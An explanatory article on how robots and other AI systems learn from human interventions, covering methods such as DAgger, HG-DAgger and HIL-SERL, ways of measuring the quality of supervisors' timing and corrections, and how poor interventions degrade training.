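# Learning from human interventions: supervisor quality and provable guarantees

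## What an intervention is and how a system learns from it

Learning from human interventions is a way of training machines that act step by step, mostly robots and self-driving cars. The machine attempts a task with the skill it has so far while a person watches. When the attempt goes wrong, the person stops the machine or temporarily takes the controls, and the record of this intervention becomes training data. The method borrows from the older methods of imitation learning, in which a machine copies recorded human behaviour, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score.

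The learner is the machine being trained. The supervisor is the person, or in some experiments the computer program, that watches the learner and can step in. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor stops or replaces what the learner is doing. Supervisors sometimes step in late or steer badly, and describing exactly how this affects the learner requires some terms from the theory of sequential decisions.

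### A peg, a hole and 200 steps

Suppose a robot arm has to put a peg in a hole. Each attempt, or *episode*, lasts at most 200 steps, at ten steps a second. At each step the arm is in some *state* $s$, which consists of the camera images and readings of the gripper's position. It then takes an *action* $a$, which moves the gripper a few millimetres. The learner chooses actions using its *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *base policy* is the policy it has before it trains on any interventions, and may come from a couple of dozen human demonstrations.

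Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The learner is not given these probabilities, which depend on friction and on how firmly the gripper holds the peg.

The *reward* is a number that the learner receives at each step. For the peg, the simplest choice is 1 at the step when it goes in and 0 at all others, which roboticists call a sparse reward. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a sparse reward from a classifier, an image-recognition model that labels each camera picture as success or failure. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 at every other step, so that taking longer lowers the total reward.

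A *discount factor* $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward once for every step before it arrives. The learner tries to maximise the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The *value* of a state is the discounted total to expect from it, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Under the sparse reward, a state $n$ steps from success has value $\gamma^n$, so value shows how many steps remain. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses this reading to score human corrections. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the setting that Zhao and colleagues use, a state 20 steps from success is worth 0.54 and a state 100 steps away is worth 0.05. An action that knocks the peg aside and adds 20 steps cuts the value nearly in half.

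A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, starting positions, a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

### The supervisor as a gating rule and a correction policy

Stepping in involves two decisions, when to do it and what to do then. Teegavarapu and colleagues accordingly write the supervisor as a pair of functions. The *gating rule* $g$ gives the probability that the supervisor intervenes at a given moment, and the *correction policy* $\pi_h$ gives the action that the supervisor then takes. With $\pi_\theta$ for the learner's policy, the arm follows a mixture of the two:

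$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s) = g(s)\,\pi_h(a\mid s) + \bigl(1-g(s)\bigr)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

At a step where $g = 0.3$, the arm has a 30 per cent chance of making the supervisor's move and a 70 per cent chance of making the learner's. The original version lets $g$ and $\pi_h$ depend on the last several steps as well as the current one, since people react to how an attempt has been going. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) uses an all-or-nothing gate, where $g$ is 0 if the supervisor judges the state safe and 1 otherwise, and nobody writes down the set of safe states.

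The formula covers a single step, but its effects run through the whole episode. Let $d_t(s)$ be the probability that the arm is in state $s$ at step $t$. One step later,

$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_t(s)\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

So $g$ and $\pi_h$ shape both which actions are recorded and which states the arm reaches. If the supervisor has a 2 per cent chance of taking over at each step, the learner reaches step 150 unaided in about one episode in twenty ($0.98^{150} \approx 0.05$). If its typical mistake is to jam the peg around that step, the record will contain few jams, however many the policy would cause on its own. A supervisor who waits longer to take over produces a record with many jams, in which every correction starts from a stuck peg. When training ends, the supervisor leaves, $g$ drops to zero, and the learner encounters whatever states its own policy leads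 to.

The supervisor and the learner also perceive different things. Kelly and colleagues give the supervisor the full state and the learner only an observation of it. A person may step in because of a grinding noise that no camera picks up, and the record then contains a takeover with no visible cause.

### Stops, takeovers and answers

The simplest intervention is the emergency stop, which Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) study in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*. The stop ends the episode, and the learner earns no further reward. By stopping the learner whenever it strays, the supervisor marks the boundary of a set of acceptable states without having to describe the set. The record contains the states up to the stop and the stop itself, but no better action, because the supervisor provides a gating rule without a correction policy.

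In a takeover, the supervisor temporarily controls the system, and the supervisor's actions are the correction. Zhao and colleagues store a marker with every step, 1 if the human chose the action and 0 if the policy did. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) want the record to also include what triggered the takeover, what the policy proposed, what the robot executed, the outcome, and the purpose of the correction. The purpose matters because a human may take control to pull the arm back from a collision or to guide a peg into a hole, and only the second demonstrates the task. Luo and colleagues judged live corrections impractical for one task, in which a robot whipped a block out of a Jenga tower, and supplied 30 demonstrations instead.

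A supervisor can also answer the learner's queries. The learner presents a state, the supervisor names an action for it, and the system records the pair. In the theory of asking for help, this supervisor is called a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that can consult a mentor in a world where some errors are irreversible. A mentor helps only when asked, so the learner gets no help with a mistake it has no doubts about, whereas a watching supervisor could step in.

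Some methods mix these forms. In *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot requests a takeover when a classifier predicts that its action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold. The supervisor then controls the robot until the actual difference falls below a second, lower threshold, when the system takes control back. ThriftyDAgger, a related method that Gao and colleagues describe, requests help in states that look novel or where the estimated chance of finishing the task is poor. *UniIntervene++* (2026) automates more of the process by having a software agent choose when to intervene, what corrective action to take and when to return control, while the human remains as a safety backstop.

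### Copying the supervisor's actions

The simplest way to learn from recorded actions is *behaviour cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning with states as inputs and human actions as the correct outputs. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

over the data set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations.

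Supervised learning assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption fails for a policy because its own actions produce its next inputs. If a clone of a good peg-inserter erred at 1 per cent of steps, and each error were independent of the last, about 87 in 100 episodes of 200 steps would contain at least one error ($1-0.99^{200}$). But errors are not independent, because the first might leave the peg three millimetres to the left of anywhere the demonstrator held it, where the clone has no data. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, and the peg drifts further out. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that in the worst case the number of mistakes grows with the square of the episode's length.

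Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the supervisor's actions in the states that the *learner* reaches:

1. The supervisor performs the task, and behaviour cloning on that record gives a first policy.
2. The learner runs the task. At each step the arm executes the supervisor's choice with probability $\beta$ and the learner's choice otherwise.
3. For every state along the way, whoever was in control, the supervisor supplies the action that he or she would take there.
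4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and training produces a new policy from the whole collection.
5. The cycle repeats with a smaller $\beta$. At the end the trainer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

Here $\beta$ takes the place of $g$ in the mixed policy, but it is a coin toss that does not depend on the state. It also does not select the data, since the supervisor labels everything.

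A planning program can do step 3 without difficulty, and Ross and colleagues used one as the supervisor for a Super Mario game. People find it awkward. With $\beta = 0$, their actions have no effect, as if they were turning a steering wheel that is not connected to the car, and Kelly and colleagues point out that people rely on seeing the effect of what they do. With $\beta$ between 0 and 1, control switches rapidly back and forth, and the machine seems to lag. People respond by overcorrecting, much as pilots can set an aircraft oscillating by trying to steady it.

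HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" version, therefore gives the supervisor unbroken stretches of control. Training again starts from a cloned policy. The learner acts until the supervisor judges that it has left the safe set, then the supervisor takes over, brings the system back and returns control. HG-DAgger adds only the supervisor's actions from these recoveries to the data set, and it retrains the policy on all the data after each round of episodes. In Kelly and colleagues' driving task, the supervisor took over by turning the steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button. The software also logged the learner's "doubt" at each takeover, measured as the disagreement among several neural networks trained on the same data, to estimate what level of doubt signals danger.

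The method is still commonly used. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a robot hand with many joints. At each takeover, the system blends from the last command before the switch to the operator's live command over two seconds, so that the fingers do not jerk. During the blend, the robot's action differs slightly from the operator's, which is a good reason to log commands and executed motions separately.

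The human gate determines who drives and, unlike in DAgger, also what the learner trains on. If the supervisor misses a problem in a state, that state adds no label.

### Learning from what the corrections lead to

Cloning trains a system to match the supervisor's skill. Reinforcement learning can in principle produce a system that exceeds it, because the system learns from the result of a correction as it would from the result of any other attempt. HIL-SERL, built by Luo and colleagues, is the usual reference point for this approach.

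It keeps two stores of past steps, known as replay buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the RL buffer stores every step taken during training. While the robot practises, the supervisor can use a hand-held controller to replace the policy's action at any step. The steps under human control also go into the demonstration buffer. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer.

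On every batch, the program first moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of what comes next, where $a'$ is an action drawn from the learner's current policy. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high $Q$, with a small bonus for staying somewhat random. The update to $Q$ uses only what followed the action $a$, so it doesn't matter who chose $a$. Suppose the supervisor frees a jammed peg and inserts it 30 steps later. The last step earns the reward, and repeated updates carry value back to the moment of freeing. If the supervisor took a clumsy detour, the reward came later and is discounted more, so a policy that later happens to find the direct route will come to prefer it.

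Storing corrections twice gives them extra weight. With 5,000 steps in the demonstration buffer and 20,000 in the RL buffer, a human step is sampled five times as often as one of the learner's own. Zhao and colleagues credit much of the success of such systems to this extra weight, because under a sparse reward successful steps are scarce early on and most of them come from people. The supervisor is also meant to intervene less over time. Luo and colleagues intervene often at first and then gradually less, making specific corrections and letting the robot explore in between.

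### Wrong moments and wrong actions

A supervisor can be imperfect in *timing* ($g$), by stepping in too early, too late, needlessly or not at all, or in *action* ($\pi_h$), by choosing poor actions once in control. Someone good at one can be bad at the other. A novice might spot every jam as it begins but fumble the peg, while an expert machinist might miss a jam because they are looking at a phone.

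Either kind of error can be random or systematic. Random error varies from one occasion to the next. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) attributes some of it to people acting on what they remember as well as what is in front of them, so the same person may act differently in the same state. Random error can also vary within a task. Zhao and colleagues found that operators hanging a decorative knot on a hook acted consistently when picking it up but not where the job needed precision. Systematic error is in the same direction every time, as when a supervisor always reacts a second late or always brings the peg down three millimetres left of the hole.

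More data reduces only random error. If corrections scatter by three millimetres around the right position, the average of 36 of them is off by about half a millimetre. If all 36 are three millimetres too far left, their average is too, and a clone will learn that offset. Averaging scattered actions can also produce a bad action. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup that can be held by the handle or the rim, where the average of two good grasps is a bad one.

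Hoque and colleagues deliberately add noise to the movements the robot executes during a takeover, but record the supervisor's noise-free action as the label. The arm therefore reaches a wider range of states while the labels stay correct. Adding the same amount of noise to the labels would only make them less accurate.

With an emergency stop, timing is the only thing a supervisor can get wrong. Ainsworth and colleagues account for mistimed stops in their analysis. A mistaken stop makes a harmless state off-limits, and the learner also loses any good attempts that pass through that state.

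## Measuring how well people intervene

A trainer can find out which of these errors supervisors make by having a few people supervise the learner in a pilot before real training depends on them. Timing and action errors need separate scores because they call for different help.

### What to record

For every step of a pilot, the log should record the time, the state, who was in control and three actions: the supervisor's, the one the robot executed and the one the policy would have taken. The policy's action is easy to omit because the policy isn't controlling the robot during a takeover, but it is needed to check whether the human did better than the robot would have. The log should also include episodes in which the supervisor did nothing, along with their outcomes, because missed interventions would otherwise go unrecorded.

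The simplest measure to compute from such a log is the *intervention ratio*, which Zhao and colleagues define as the fraction of steps in an episode that are under human control. It measures how much work the human did, but it is a poor measure of how well they supervised. A ratio of 0.3 could come from a good supervisor overseeing a bad policy or a nervous supervisor overseeing a good one. To tell these apart, we would need to know what the robot would have done if left alone, which we can't observe once the human intervenes. Experimenters get around this by fixing the robot's behaviour in advance.

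### Timing against a known outcome

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scripted a robot's successes and failures so that every trial had a right answer about whether to intervene. Sixty people each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes, and could grab the arm and guide it at any time. They believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed plans. The plans succeeded in 75 per cent of trials for half of the participants and in 25 per cent for the other half. A *missed correction* is a planned failure that the participant let happen, and an *unnecessary correction* is a planned success that the participant interrupted.

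People corrected the good robot more readily than the bad one, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues expected. They missed 11.3 per cent of the bad robot's failures but only 2.8 per cent of the good robot's. They needlessly corrected 2.0 per cent of the bad robot's successes and 9.8 per cent of the good robot's. They also waited longer to correct the bad robot. With ordinary, efficient movement, about 5 per cent of its path remained when people stepped in, compared with 14 per cent for the good robot. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

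For an average participant, those rates work out roughly as follows:

| | Bad robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures | 48 | 16 |
| Failures the participant missed | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Planned successes | 16 | 48 |
| Successes the participant corrected | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Trials the participant left alone | 21.1 | 43.7 |
| Share of those trials that were failures | 26% | 1% |

The last row matters to anyone who wants to treat the absence of an intervention as approval. With the good robot that is nearly always safe, and with the bad robot it is wrong about a quarter of the time. (Wang and colleagues print quite different averages for this quantity, 4.1 per cent for the bad robot and 7.1 per cent for the good one, which are hard to square with their own miss rates. It is a good reason to keep the raw counts.)

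A learner usually starts out bad and improves with training, so a supervisor's errors may shift from missed failures to needless corrections. The study can't confirm this because different people saw the two robots, but the possible shift is a reason to run a pilot with an early policy and again with a later one. Participants also missed more failures in the first half of their session than in the second, so a short pilot partly measures lack of practice.

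### Novices and experts in a tunnel

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) used recordings instead. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. In three of them, the robot eventually got stuck, for example in a narrow passage or at a dead end. In the other, it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Participants could intervene once per tunnel system by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to.

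Everyone saw the same recording up to that moment, so the researchers could time all the interventions on the same scale, with zero set at ten seconds after the robot reached its failure point. To score each waypoint, they ran the simulation forward from it and compared the area the robot then explored with the area it explored on its own.

The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Intervening early didn't help the novices much, since the area explored afterward was not significantly different from what the robot explored unaided ($p = 0.13$). The robot explored more after interventions by the other two groups than it did unaided. Experienced participants steered the robot away from the trouble, while novices and intermediates often sent it on detours, and in one tunnel they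 directed it into the narrow passage. In the tunnel where the robot made a bad choice instead of getting stuck, it did better alone than with human help. The bad choice came near the end of the mission, and only a few people noticed it.

Novices were also as confident as experts. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for intermediates, though only 19 of the 27 answered. A trainer who picks supervisors by asking them how well they did would have trouble telling novices from experts.

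Jiang and colleagues also asked who should start an intervention. Twenty-five of the 27 participants said they would help if the robot asked, and most preferred it to ask. This preference seemed stronger among novices than experts, but the difference was not statistically significant. A robot that asks for help takes over part of the timing decision, which these novices handled differently from the experts.

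Five experts is very few, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The 27 people made 108 interventions, and the degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that the analysis treated them as independent. Each person made four, though, and those four are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the $p$-values suggest. Nobody trained a policy on the interventions either, and an early waypoint that brings no progress in the tunnel could still be a good training example.

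### Interruptions of software agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, interrupt it more often than newer users. Users with around ten sessions behind them interrupted 5 per cent of turns (each turn begins with a message from the user), and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. The experienced users also let the agent run without approving its actions in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 per cent for newer users. A newcomer who approves every action beforehand has little reason to interrupt.

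Counting interruptions per action instead of per turn could change this picture. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a message from a user with expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions by the agent, and a message from a novice about 5. If the experienced users resemble those experts, their 9 per cent of turns might be a lower rate per action than new users' 5 per cent. The two analyses group users differently, so this is only a rough check. Anthropic has since changed the default setting, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so many new users no longer start out approving each action. None of these figures measures the quality of interventions, because nobody knows which interruptions were necessary.

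### What makes people step in

The rate of missed corrections measures how often timing goes wrong, but not what the supervisor is reacting to. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 3,585 corrections by 120 people, many of whom waited until the very end of the robot's motion. The researchers trained a model to predict the moment of correction from seven features of the motion, including its direction, its consistency and its distance from the goal. It did better than a model that used only path efficiency. Removing the distance to the goal mostly improved the predictions, so people seem to watch how the robot moves more than how far it has to go.

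They conclude that the decision to intervene depends on the history of the motion as well as the current state. This is plausible, but comparing their two models does not isolate the effect of history, because both had access to it.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the point more directly. Eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. For each task, the researchers also trained a *reference policy* to stand in for the best way of doing the task, along with its value functions $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

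They used these to compare two explanations for takeovers. If people react to a bad action, the robot's actions should be worse just before a takeover than at other times. But the value of the robot's action, relative to the best action available, was nearly the same in both cases. If people react to a lack of progress, the change in value over the last $k$ steps, $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, should be lower before a takeover, and it was for every participant and every task.

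A robot that moves back and forth beside the hole without inserting the peg shows the difference. Each small move wastes only about one step, which nobody would notice. But after two seconds the peg is no closer to going in, and the supervisor reaches for the controls.

Participants were told to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the result may partly reflect those instructions. Stalling also leaves much about when people intervene unexplained. The researchers built a simulated supervisor that reacts to stalls, but only 17.5 per cent of the interventions it predicted on held-out data matched real ones, compared with 8.4 per cent for random guessing.

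### Scoring the action

The reference policy also allows a score for what people do once they have control. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of steps to the goal if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the reference policy, and let $a^*$ be the best action in that state. Teegavarapu and colleagues define the suboptimality of $a$ as

$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

A score of 1 means that no other action would have been better, and a higher score means that the action caused a delay. If the best action leaves the peg 20 steps from the hole and the human's action leaves it 60 steps away, the score is $60/20 = 3$.

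Nobody can count these steps directly, because the episode only continues in one way. They have to come from the value function. Under the sparse reward, value is $\gamma$ to the power of the steps remaining, so the logarithm to base $\gamma$ gives back the number of steps:

$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)} = \frac{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a)}{\log_\gamma Q^*(s,a^*)}$$

In the example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the best action has value $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ and the human's action has value $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$. The logarithms are 20 and 60, and the score is 3 again. Dividing the values themselves would give 0.67, which makes the human's action look two-thirds as good, and this ratio would change with $\gamma$. The derivation depends on the sparse reward, because under a reward with a small penalty at every step, like the one Zhao and colleagues use, the logarithm of the value no longer equals the number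 of steps.

The human interventions had a mean suboptimality of 3.16. Complete demonstrations scored 1.91, and the reference policy scores 1.00 by construction. Interventions scored worse than demonstrations for all eight participants.

Each score concerns a single action, after which the reference policy takes over, so 3.16 does not mean that people take three times as long as necessary. One bad nudge of a few millimetres usually adds a couple of steps, which hardly changes the score when the goal is 100 steps away but can double it when the goal is 2 steps away. The score also rises when an action makes failure more likely, because that lowers the value. An action that keeps the peg 20 steps from the hole but has a one in three chance of dropping it for good scores about 3, the same as an action that wastes 40 steps. The measure therefore mixes delay with risk, and it relies on a neural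 network's estimate of both. It is more useful for comparing people, or for comparing interventions with demonstrations, than as a literal count of lost time.

A takeover lasts many steps, so Teegavarapu and colleagues also score it as a whole. For a takeover of $k$ steps that starts in state $s_t$,

$$\text{Progress} = \frac{\log_\gamma V^*(s_t) - \log_\gamma V^*(s_{t+k})}{k}$$

Each logarithm is a distance to the goal in steps, so the score is the reduction in distance per step taken. A supervisor who spends 40 steps moving the peg from 60 steps away to 30 steps away scores $30/40 = 0.75$. If the peg instead ends up 70 steps away, the score is $-0.25$.

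In the study, 83.0 per cent of takeover segments scored below 1. That is not very damning, since 1 means progress at the pace of the reference policy. The 30.1 per cent that scored below zero are more worrying, because in those segments the human handed back a robot that was further from success than when they took over.

Still, the human's action at a corrected step was better than the one the robot would have taken more often than not. This was true of 51.8 per cent of corrections for the weakest participant, which is barely above chance, and 69.9 per cent for the strongest. This is probably the most practical of the measures for a trainer choosing supervisors, because it compares the human with the policy they are supposed to improve.

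Some of these "errors" may just be different ways of doing the task. The human actions also tended to have lower value than those of the final trained policy, although the people and the policy both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the lower values to differences in strategy, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. If the reference policy always grasps from the left, a person who starts a good grasp from the right will appear to be moving away from the goal.

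### Measures for a real robot

All these scores require a policy that can already do the task. A trainer can train one in a simulator just for measurement, but on a real robot, anyone who already had such a policy would have little need for the supervisor.

Zhao and colleagues instead have the supervisor perform the whole task and count the *steps per successful episode*. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, their skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and their unskilled operator 125. The ratio of the two, $125/99 \approx 1.26$, works like a crude version of the suboptimality ratio, with the best available human in place of the reference policy.

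This speed measure counts only successful attempts, so it needs to be reported with the success rate. Otherwise, an operator who fails all the difficult attempts can look fast. The measure also covers full demonstrations rather than takeovers, which begin with problems such as a jammed peg or a half-dropped block. The eight participants above did worse in takeovers than in full demonstrations. A better test would start everyone from the same set of stuck positions.

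The number of steps per episode doesn't show where in the task a person struggles, but a trainer can find out by measuring how much the person's actions vary in similar states. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) proposes grouping states that lie within a chosen distance of each other and computing the variance of the actions in each group. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) uses a fixed number of nearest neighbours instead. Suppose a supervisor moves the peg sideways by 3, −2, 4 and −1 millimetres in four takeovers near the hole. The standard deviation is about 2.5 millimetres. If the same supervisor's movements when picking up the peg are 3, 3, 4 and 2 millimetres, the standard deviation is only about 0.7 millimetres, so the trainer knows to focus on the movements near the hole.

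How consistent a supervisor seems depends on which states count as similar. *How to Train Your Robots?* compares states by the robot's own position, which ignores the objects around it. If the hole moves between episodes, a supervisor who correctly follows it will seem inconsistent.

Zhao and colleagues show this kind of variation as a graph over time. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to 20 demonstrations of hanging the decorative knot, and plotted its entropy at each point along one of the movements. For actions with $d$ dimensions and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the entropy is

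$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\bigl[(2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma\bigr]$$

so it rises as the actions spread out. If the standard deviation doubles in all six dimensions of the gripper's movement, $H$ goes up by $6\ln 2 \approx 4.2$. The operators' inconsistency near the hook appears as a stretch of high entropy. The plot needs no reward and no reference policy, only a couple of dozen recordings.

But high entropy has more than one possible cause. A person who alternates between two good grasps produces a wide spread, just like a person who is guessing. The equipment can also widen the spread. In *Hardware-as-Regularization*, Ichiwara, Kaida and Ishida (2026) had one expert and four novices steer a simulated robot with three versions of a control arm, a jointed device that the operator moves by hand and the robot copies. Because the arm has seven joints, the elbow can be in many positions for the same gripper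 position, and on a plain arm it drifts. The joint angles varied by 20.1 degrees on average with the plain arm and by 5.2 degrees with springs that pull each joint towards a neutral posture.

The same five people were about four times as consistent with a better device. The device also affected training. Policies trained on the expert's demonstrations stacked blocks in 73.3 per cent of trials when the arm had springs and 36.7 per cent when it did not. A trainer who compares two supervisors should give them the same controls, and should check whether the controls are at fault before blaming the supervisors.

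*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) scores movements without comparing them to anything. It computes a single number from a movement's frequencies, which is higher when the operator wobbles and makes many small corrections. By design, the score does not depend on whether the task succeeded, which makes it easy to compute. It may help identify people who are struggling with the controls, but a smooth movement can still go to the wrong place.

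Consistency has the same limitation. The supervisor who always brings the peg down three millimetres left of the hole would have almost no spread, low entropy and a very smooth trajectory. To detect the error, the trainer has to measure where the peg ends up.

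## How poor interventions damage training

Some poor interventions add bad actions to the training data. Others exclude states and outcomes that the learner needed to see, or leave it with a skill that works only while the supervisor is present.

### Copying wrong and hesitant actions

How much a clone suffers from copying its supervisor's errors depends on how good the learner already was.

A supervisor can help a weak learner and then make it worse once it has improved. Suppose an episode contains five critical choices, such as which way to tilt the peg, and one wrong choice ruins the attempt. A base policy that is right 92 per cent of the time succeeds in $0.92^5$, or 66 per cent, of episodes. The supervisor's corrections are right 90 per cent of the time. If the learner clones them and picks each action as often as it appears in the data, it succeeds in $0.90^5$, or 59 per cent. But a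 base policy that is right only 70 per cent of the time succeeds in 17 per cent of episodes, so the same corrections would more than triple its success rate.

The same person could still be an excellent backstop. If they take over whenever the robot is about to choose wrongly, robot and human together are right $0.92 + 0.08 \times 0.90 = 99.2$ per cent of the time, and 96 per cent of episodes succeed. The harm comes from applying the corrections to situations the robot used to handle by itself. A learner could keep the 96 per cent if it recognised the 8 per cent of cases where it goes wrong and changed its behaviour only there, but it can't do this if those cases look the same as the others.

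The learner could also take the most common action in the data instead of sampling. If the supervisor's errors are random and the learner has five corrections for each situation, the most common action is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, and about 96 per cent of episodes succeed. With eleven corrections, more than 99 per cent succeed. If the supervisor instead always tilts a left-leaning peg the wrong way, and the peg leans left at one choice in ten, the supervisor is still right 90 per cent of the time. But the most common action for a left-leaning peg is then the wrong one, so the success rate stays at 59 per cent however many corrections the learner gets.

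Hesitation after a takeover is a systematic error of this kind. *ROVE* (2026), by XPENG Robotics and three universities, studies takeovers of a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. The robot pauses while an operator in a virtual-reality headset matches their own body and hands to its pose. Because the match is never exact and the operator has little sense of touch through the robot, even skilled operators start by pulling the hand back or pausing to adapt. A clone learns to do this too.

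The robot had two tasks, wiping marks off a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. On both, HG-DAgger performed worse than the base policy, which had trained only on demonstrations, and the robot often hesitated when running it. Each policy had 20 test trials at the whiteboard and 30 at the toaster, so a gap of one or two successes would mean little. The toaster result is a bit surprising, because people controlled the robot for only 4.5 per cent of the time in the intervention episodes, and the base policy had trained on 220 demonstrations. Perhaps the corrections mattered so much because they were concentrated at the slot, usually after the robot had missed it three to five times.

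The episodes themselves were useful. ROVE's own method, which favours actions with high estimated value, reached 80 per cent success at the whiteboard and 87 per cent at the toaster after three rounds of such data. That method also did worse when the researchers counted the hesitant phase as part of the recovery, with success at the whiteboard falling from 65 to 50 per cent in one comparison. The difference is three successes in 20 trials, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the other results.

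The learner can also copy its own mistakes if the trainer treats every step without an intervention as a good one. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated arm that moves strawberries. A person decided when to take over, and a motion-planning program supplied competent corrections. HG-DAgger raised the success rate from 53 to 93 per cent over four rounds. Cloning every step, including those the robot took unaided, gave a success rate of 0.4 per cent after one round and 11 per cent after four.

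On a second task, where a robot with a large pretrained model opened a fridge and picked up a radio, cloning everything did almost as well as HG-DAgger (88 against 90 per cent). The damage therefore depends on the task and the model. It should be worse when the supervisor misses failures, because more of the unaided steps will be mistakes.

### Taking over too early or too late

When a supervisor takes over, nobody finds out what the learner's action would have led to. Suppose the peg touches the rim of the hole, and the learner would manage to slide it in on half its attempts. If a nervous supervisor takes over at first contact in every episode, the record contains no slides, successful or failed. A cloned policy learns to do whatever the supervisor does at the rim. A reinforcement learner still estimates the value of sliding, but it has to guess from the results of other actions.

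Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of interventions mattered most for HIL-SERL and for ConRFT, a related method that fine-tunes large pretrained robot models. They explain that both need the robot's own experience to estimate values accurately. In states where the best action was uncertain, letting the robot explore within safe limits often worked better than frequent guidance. They base this advice on many training sessions and did not test it in a controlled comparison.

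In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of intervention timing, using behaviour cloning. A simulated arm had to open a drawer and then grasp an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. A scripted expert took over at one of six fixed moments and finished the episode. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the same base policy on the recordings from each moment, giving every copy the same number of expert actions. The copy trained on immediate takeovers succeeded in 42 per cent of trials, while the copy trained on takeovers at step 80 succeeded in 78 per cent.

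The expert was equally competent in both cases. But when an expert takes over immediately, much of the data covers opening the drawer, which the base policy could already do. This wastes data more than it damages training, since a trainer with an unlimited budget would eventually record enough grasps either way.

Late takeovers cause a different problem. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mulligan* that when a robot drops an object on the way to its destination, the correction shows how to pick it up again, but the robot needed to learn how to carry it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a supervisor who steps in just before a vehicle hits a tree. The vehicle learns to avoid trees, but may not learn to stay on its path. In their simulations, delayed interventions were less effective overall than prompt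 ones, even though delays could in principle have made the policy more robust by showing it more recoveries.

The *TimelyDAgger* experiments suggest how large this harm can be. They imitated a human supervisor with a rule that handed control to the expert only after a failure. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and model, this produced a worse policy than the same number of expert actions from complete demonstrations. On the drawer task it reached 35 per cent. A real supervisor often sees a failure coming, so the rule probably exaggerates how late people intervene.

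Zhu and colleagues model a supervisor who intervenes when the errors within a recent window add up to more than a threshold:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Here $c^*$ is the cost that the supervisor privately assigns to each action, $w$ is the length of the window and $\alpha$ is the supervisor's tolerance. A distracted supervisor has a high $\alpha$. $\alpha$ is also assumed to rise as the policy improves and the supervisor comes to trust it, so that later rounds contain more late takeovers. The people who supervised the simulations sometimes reacted too late, or waited to see whether the system would recover. But in the shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues, people corrected the more competent robot earlier, so it isn't clear that delays grow as a learner improves.

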